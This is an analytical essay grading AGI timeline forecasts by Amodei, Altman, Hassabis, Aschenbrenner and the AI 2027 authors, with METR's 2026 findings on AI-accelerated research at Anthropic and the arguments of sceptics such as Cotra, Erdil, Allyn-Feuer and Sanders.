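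Two of Amodei's shorter-term predictions did not come true on time. In 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Keenable cites later estimates that AI wrote 25–30% of code at major companies. Anthropic says Claude Code writes most of its own code, which *Timeline* calls plausible if one counts the lines that engineers merge. But staff reported productivity gains of only 20–40%, so even an accurate forecast of AI's share of the code would have overstated how much AI sped up the work.

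Sam Altman's statements are harder to score because he mixes forecasts, hopes and plans. According to the EA Crux Project, he has predicted AGI within the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and superintelligence in a "few thousand days". He wrote the second prediction in September 2024, so two thousand days would end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032. His January 2025 statement that he was "confident we know how to build AGI" has no deadline, and he has also called AGI "a very sloppy term".

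Altman described March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher and said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which was relaying The Guardian.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent systems and wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". This was more cautious than people often make it sound, because "could" is consistent with giving it only a 10% chance.

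In March 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected human-level AI in "5 to 10 years", or between 2030 and 2035. In 2026 he said "maybe within the next five years", provided researchers make one or two more breakthroughs as important as AlphaGo or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also sets a higher standard for human-level AI than most, requiring a system that could invent a game like Go or come up with relativity.

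### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, showed the calculation behind his date. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. He started from "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the software. He expected each to grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of √10) a year, so together they would grow by

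√10 × √10 = 10 times a year

That growth amounts to a factor of 10,000 from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027. Aschenbrenner argued that it would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work independently. He expected AI to automate more than 90% of AI research in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence in 2028 or 2029.

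According to *Timeline*, his figures for computing and energy have been of the right order of magnitude so far. But his date for AGI depends on what AI will be able to do with that computing power, which is harder to predict than the amount. He also expected the US government to take over the development of AGI by 2027 or 2028. It has tested AI models and signed agreements with the companies, but has not taken them over.

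| Who and when | Event | Type of statement | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | "Vastly smarter" AI | Forecast | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | Smarter than any single human | Forecast, "probably" | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Musk | AGI | Forecast | End of 2026 | Pending, very unlikely |
| Critch | AGI | Forecast, 45% | End of 2026 | Pending |
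| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Forecast | Early 2027 | Pending |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI does an AI researcher's job | Hedged, "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Pending |
| Altman, 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target | March 2028 | Pending |
| Altman | AGI | Forecast | January 2029 | Pending |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Superintelligence | Hedged, "could" | End of the decade | Cannot fail as worded |
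| Hassabis, 2025 | Human-level AI | Forecast, as a range | 2030–2035 | Pending |

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing how AI would develop over the next five years. Readers could therefore check his predictions long before any AGI deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* concluded that he "got it all right" but listed exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

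Kokotajlo thus underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve and overestimated how quickly one of its effects on society would appear. Surveyed researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

The praise should be discounted somewhat because Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. The post also became famous largely because it did well, and nobody grades the forgotten scenarios from 2021. Some of its successful predictions may have been common opinion among people who followed language models closely, so a fair test would compare it with what other well-informed people expected at the time. It is still much better evidence of skill than a single correct date would be, because Kokotajlo predicted a sequence of events before ChatGPT existed.

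### How AI 2027 reached "65% of the predicted pace"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company by early 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as "highly uncertain, of course".

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and accepted that particular details might be unlikely. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all coming true (0.8¹⁰), so one wrong detail is weak evidence against the rest. It makes more sense to compare the pace of events with the pace in the story.

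The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace score, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
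| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI can do | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04 or 0.66 of the pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Estimate later revised | Well behind |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027 predicted that its fictional AI company would be worth $500 billion about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, around a third of the predicted pace. AI scores on SWE-bench rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also expected too much progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%.

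The method of averaging made a large difference. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and weighting all 15 equally gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project thought this gave computing too much weight, so it averaged within each category and then across categories. This gave 58–66%, which it summarised as "roughly 65%". If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. Using the lower figure therefore seems reasonable, and it made the scenario look worse.

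A pace can be turned into a date by dividing the time the scenario allowed by the pace. From April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 21 months, and

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which puts the automation of coding in late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

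Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions came true on schedule. AI agents that could run errands on a computer appeared in mid-2025, but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy to make. The AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was already true when it published the scenario. It overestimated the leading company's advantage, which it had put at three to nine months and now estimates at zero to two months.

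### The later grade of 70–90%

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revisited the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They found that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and how they were averaged, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. At that pace, the scenario's 21 months until AI automates coding would become 28, which puts the date in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028.

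The rise from 65% to 75% does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. The August grading dropped the old predictions for late-2025 computing power and mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench prediction, which had missed badly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also graded the speed-up of AI research separately for public models and for those used inside companies. Its worst numerical miss was the prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion, because the poll it used showed no change. Contrary to the scenario, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted.

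### The authors' own dates

The AI Futures Project tracks several milestones short of superintelligence. An "automated coder" is AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
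|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first revision, in 2025, was to later dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had new measurements of the length of coding task AI could complete, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the task length required of an automated coder from three years of work to one. This second change rests on judgement rather than measurement,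 and it accounts for about six months of the total shift of about a year and a half, because dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) at four months each.

By August they preferred to extrapolate the "uplift" that AI gives programmers, meaning how many times faster they work with it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

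5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift well. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought that was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would delay the date to 2030.

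METR's November report then changed their forecasts far more than any earlier evidence had. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which put events five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this at less than 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

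"Five months ahead" and "75% of the pace" are compatible because the 75% figure averages many predictions, while the five-month figure covers only the speed-up of AI research. That prediction was one of the scenario's weakest in the first grading, but by November the best available estimate put it ahead. The evidence comes from a single company, which redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

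Others read the same report differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, noted that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the move towards earlier dates was broadly right and in many cases overdue, but worried that some people were taking it too far. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the companies agree to one, as Amodei has urged, the forecasts will no longer apply, and missed dates would not show that they were wrong.

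### What critics said

The most detailed attack on the original model came from a blogger known as titotal, whose critique the team answered, as Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project* records. One objection concerned the assumption, in part of the model, that each doubling of AI's task length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all the later ones together with it take

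d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d/(1 − 0.9) = 10d

So if d is 4.5 months, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within 45 months, however short the tasks it can do today. A model with this assumption predicts a date within a few years almost regardless of the data. By August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors agreed that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what task length an automated coder would need.

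A second problem was an error in a published graph. Progress on task length has been 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. The AI Futures Project reported both figures, which is fair, but readers in 2025 could have judged only the published curve.

The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland himself said 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, he thought his date looked better than the model's. Three months later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. He may have been right that the model was flawed but have misjudged the direction of its error.

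From the start, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters predicted, partly because AI companies might put commercial products ahead of the race to AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction" (HotNews.ro carries the remark in Romanian). Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, said in the same article that AI would need many more practical skills and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change. Such a delay would not directly contradict a forecast about research inside AI companies, which might progress for some time before society changed much.

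In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one critic predicted that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's finding makes the second prediction less likely to hold, although human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic.

Some people have objected to the self-grading. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts focused on the pace for research uplift, which was only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level, not because growth had been so slow. Some readers of the grading post complained that certain predictions were too vague to grade, such as the claim that companies would update models "frequently". Others pointed out that the data on uplift were mostly people's own impressions.

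An outside check was less severe than the AI Futures Project's own assessment. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. That is five months' progress in six, or about 83% of the predicted pace, though the check covered only the predictions that were easiest to verify. There is little sign that the AI Futures Project graded itself generously, but it chose the measures, the weights and the items to drop, and each choice could move the result by 10 percentage points or more.

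### How individual forecasters revised their dates

Other forecasters changed their minds in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts, including those of Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. It uses one definition: "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans".

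Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the tracked forecasts moved earlier, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu's. During 2025, several moved later, including those of Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

The definition fits some of the forecasts loosely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a companion post, explains that some people used different definitions at different times, that the chart rounds all forecasts to four dates, and that its author had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. A small movement on the chart may therefore reflect a change of definition. The overall direction the forecasts share is more reliable, but they aren't 15 independent pieces of evidence, because the forecasters read the same news and often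 read one another.

FutureSearch also points out that someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but is sure they will say 50% next month, should say 50% now. When forecasters all move their dates one way, then the other, and then back within three years, either the evidence kept surprising them or they overreacted to the latest models. In both cases, a forecaster's date could easily move by a year or two within months.

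### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived and that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

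The most striking evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all the environments. Astra scored 99.9% on one set-up and 62.7% on another.

The same model produced both scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the first set-up let Astra keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard set-up discards that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions, which makes the lower score better for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score is the better measure of what Astra can do with the software OpenAI built for it, and it is impressive because Astra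 used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

Neither score establishes AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that either does, because the environments are closed and predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that OpenAI's rivals have no access to the special set-up.

OpenAI's charter sets a stricter test, requiring AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The comparison is inconclusive without human scores on the same tasks, but these results don't suggest that Astra outperforms humans at most office work, let alone most work of all kinds. On the present evidence, Brockman's claim therefore doesn't meet his company's published definition.

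Huang did not define AGI in September. In 2024 he had defined it as passing a set of tests about 8% better than most people, and predicted it would arrive within five years. Astra might well meet that standard, depending on the tests. But Huang had said in November 2025 that AGI was "already here today" for practical purposes, so by his own account it arrived before Astra.

Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence. He estimated that Astra meets one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. But that list is a flawed test of AGI because it includes Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books, which almost no human could produce. A machine could fall well short of it and still match most people at most intellectual work.

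| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not on the published evidence |
| Huang, 2024: beats most people by 8% on a set of tests | Possibly, depending on the tests |
| Marcus and Brundage: ten demanding tasks | One or two of them, by Marcus's estimate |
| HLMI: every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |

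Accepting Huang's claim also changes how earlier forecasts score. Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026 becomes a success, and Critch's 45% forecast scores 0.30. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter or the definition of HLMI, Musk's prediction is on course to fail and Critch's is on course to score 0.20.

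## Why do some forecasters put AGI decades away?

Most forecasters who expect AGI in the 2040s or later accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that it can keep up this pace without far more computing power and money, or that its success at coding and mathematics will soon extend to all other work. The median expert on the LEAP panel forecasts AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that AI can't yet speed up its own development much, but it counts less against the arguments about reliability, physical work and slow adoption.

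### Many steps that must all succeed

One of the lowest estimates comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI. They were answering a contest question about AI that could quickly and cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. They took the question to require that such AI already be in wide use. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

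| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% |
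| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The product of many probabilities can be small even when none of them is small. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 90% each, it is 35%. For an overall chance of 10%, the steps would need to average about 79%.

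The usual reply is that the steps are correlated. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with an even chance of each, and every step has a 90% chance in the easy case and 30% in the hard one. Someone who looks at any single step will say 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But the real chance is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

because each success makes it more likely that AGI is the easy kind. Once the first step has succeeded, the chance of the second rises from 60% to 75%, and by the tenth it is almost 90%.

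Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say their figures already assume a world on its way to AGI, in which companies build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also think early success makes some later steps harder, since a country that saw a rival about to get AGI might start a war. This is a fair answer, but it is difficult to fully imagine four steps succeeding when estimating the fifth. In a world that already had AI and robots cheaper than human workers, investors would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories, so 46% looks low.

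The 16% for running costs depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Ege Erdil, who also expects AGI to take a long time, uses 10¹⁵, at least 100,000 times fewer. Erdil's figure would roughly eliminate the cost gap that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see between computers and brains. But even if that step were certain, the product of their probabilities would rise only to 2.5%.

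Their definition of AGI matters more. They put the chance of having the algorithms by 2043 at 60%, and the chance of having both the algorithms and fast learning at 24%. People who quote "under 1%" as the chance that AI will be as clever as a person by 2043 are therefore misreading them. The events of 2026 don't settle whether the later steps will happen, though calls by the heads of AI companies for a slowdown make a deliberate delay easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

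### Cotra's comparison with the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast based on computing needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. These included the computing power of the human brain and all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and then estimated when AI developers would have enough effective compute (hardware and software efficiency combined).

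If training AGI takes F times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

t = log F / log g

The gap was roughly a factor of a trillion (10¹²). Cotra expected growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would close the gap in 22 years, by 2042. Her full model gave weight to all the anchors and assumed that growth in spending would slow, so its median was in the early 2050s.

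In a 2025 check, John Crox used Epoch AI figures to estimate that growth had been about 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the same gap takes 12 years to close. Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices well. Her big mistake was about software efficiency, which she expected to grow by about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

Cotra had based her estimate of software progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But by then image recognition was an easy task with few large improvements left, and progress on the hardest tasks was much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on software than on any other part of the model.

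In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She said she had lowered her threshold because AI that automated research would be enough to transform the world, and that training on short tasks now seemed more likely to suffice. Tom Davidson's later version of the model had given 2043, but when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the date became 2030.

This largely removes one argument for a distant date, that computing power will take until mid-century to reach the level of the brain. But it doesn't prove AGI will arrive in 2030, because the anchors are still guesses. As the machine-learning blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out, a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers. If developers pass the estimated requirement in the early 2030s and AGI does not appear, the anchors will have been wrong too.

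### METR's time horizon

Cotra's model also distinguished between tasks that take a person seconds, weeks or years. METR has since turned this idea into a measurement by giving AI systems software tasks and timing skilled people on the same kinds of task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the first version, which combined three sets of tasks. They ranged from 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress over eight hours.

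METR fits a curve to each system's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time a person needs, so a system with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the best horizon at about six hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. The expected date for longer tasks depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles:

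| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's average since 2019 | 3.3 times | 24 months |
| 4 months, Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 8 times | 14 months |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024 | 17 times | 10 months |

Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% but only about three hours at 80%, according to the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. If h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length, the curve for a task of length t is

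P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

If h is 16 hours and P is 80% at three hours, b is about 0.83. On that curve, the system would be 95% reliable only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes. The 95% and 99% figures extend the curve beyond what METR reports, but they show why an employer can't hand two days of work to a system with a 16-hour horizon and stop checking it.

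METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, so measuring it requires enough tasks that the system fails. METR's present set has few tasks that long, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. Clark also reports that Cotra thought it reasonable to expect systems to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would require the horizon to double about every three and a half months from early 2026, but METR's present tasks couldn't confirm it.

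These measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can manage only brief, isolated tasks, but they provide little evidence about how well it handles work that has unclear goals or involves other people.

### Abilities that language models lack

Some researchers expect a long wait because they think today's systems lack something essential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models have no working model of the physical world, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, stresses touch, which people rely on for skilled work with their hands and robots have hardly begun to master. In 2018 he predicted that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog was about 30 years away.

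Andrej Karpathy, a former research leader at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He complained that AI agents could not remember what people taught them, were poor at operating a computer and could not handle enough kinds of input. Gary Marcus, who rejected the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, described Anthropic's progress in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* as faster coding "entirely under human control" and said AGI would need new ideas.

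Astra's results on operating a computer and on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show that some of the gaps have narrowed. Defenders of early dates can also point to how suddenly AI became good at mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet one reportedly solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. He expects AI to improve at AI research in the same way, because that field also rewards persistence and has many easy gains left.

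Naam points out that even the best models still need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. None of the 2026 test results show that robots have skilful hands, so they barely weaken Brooks's argument, though it matters only if AGI has to do physical work.

A missing ability is also a weak basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. If AGI needs a new idea, someone may have it next year or in 2060. Marcus's argument gives no reason to think either is more likely, so it justifies a wide range of dates. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is easier to check because it is a judgement about how long it will take to solve a list of known problems, and observers can follow each problem separately.

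### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish inventing a method, building a useful product from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas such as medicine.

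In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three years.

However, slow adoption need not delay AGI itself, since a machine able to do the work can exist for years before most firms use it.

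*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason why slow adoption might also hold back AI's abilities. It argues that an AI can become good at solving problems only if it encounters them, and that most problems exist only in the real world, where experience takes time. An AI in a data centre could then become superhuman at mathematics, where it can find problems without real-world experience, but not at running a company. AI has so far improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because developers have also worked hardest on those tasks.

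### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, made one of the few forecasts of long timelines that includes a calculation. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work, meaning all jobs that people can do from home, was about 20 years away, or 2045. He gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten years.

Erdil started with the wages of Americans in jobs that can be done remotely, which total about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for countries where fewer jobs are of this kind, and got about $20 trillion. He assumed that AI able to do all this work would bring in revenue on that scale. In 2024 customers spent around $100 billion on Nvidia's chips, so the industry would have to grow about 200-fold. That is nearly eight doublings, which would take about eight years at one doubling a year.

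But Erdil expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. If the first doubling takes a year and growth slows by a share s with each doubling, every doubling takes 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before. Eight doublings then take

- 8 years with no slowdown
- 20 years if growth slows by 20% each time
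- 38 years if it slows by 30% each time.

Erdil thought about 30% was plausible and said his conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure. Some slowdown is enough to rule out the earliest dates under this method, but whether the answer is 2045 or the 2060s depends on a number nobody can measure yet.

Erdil reached a similar date by comparing computing power. He expected that in 20 years a yearly budget of $10 trillion would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, and he thought AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. Many people expect AI to need far less, because computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people. Erdil replied that this advantage shrinks on tasks that evolution has adapted the brain for. He estimated the advantage at about 1,000 times for translation and less than ten times for web research.

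The slowdown has not yet happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, faster than one doubling a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautions that much of the recent acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which can happen only once. Two more years of tripling would cast serious doubt on Erdil's date, while slower growth over that period would support it.

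### Can computing power and spending keep growing?

The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, much faster than chips have become cheaper, so companies have had to spend much more on each new model. If the cost of a training run tripled every year, it would rise from $1 billion now to $729 billion in six years. At some point, growth in this computation has to slow to roughly the pace at which chips improve and the economy grows, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

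Local opposition is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 data-centre projects being cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. *METR Time Horizons* explains one way this could happen. Companies have recently put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. They could expand it quickly while it was a tiny part of their spending, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total spending. The post therefore forecast that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It still gave a median of three years to AGI, so someone can accept the slowdown and expect AGI soon.

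Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much a computing limit would matter. Effective compute grew 10.7 times a year because hardware use grew 3.6 times and software efficiency tripled. If hardware use stopped growing altogether and software kept tripling in efficiency, progress would continue at

log 3 / log 10.7 ≈ 46%

of its former pace. A ten-year wait would become about 22 years. The slowdown would be worse if better software depends on more hardware. Erdil thinks it does, because researchers need large experiments to find improvements and many of those improvements work only in large models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the opposite possibility, that AI researchers could improve software fast enough to keep progress accelerating on existing chips.

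METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best evidence from 2026 on this question. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. This makes a sharp slowdown in 2027 less likely, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether anyone can pay for ten more years of growth.

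### Does AI speed up AI research enough?

Many early dates for AGI depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, worked out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if AI companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

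The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities. The first is how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this at 1. The second, x, is the share by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The third is how much AI's capability rises with software efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself if

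1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

A one-point improvement, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

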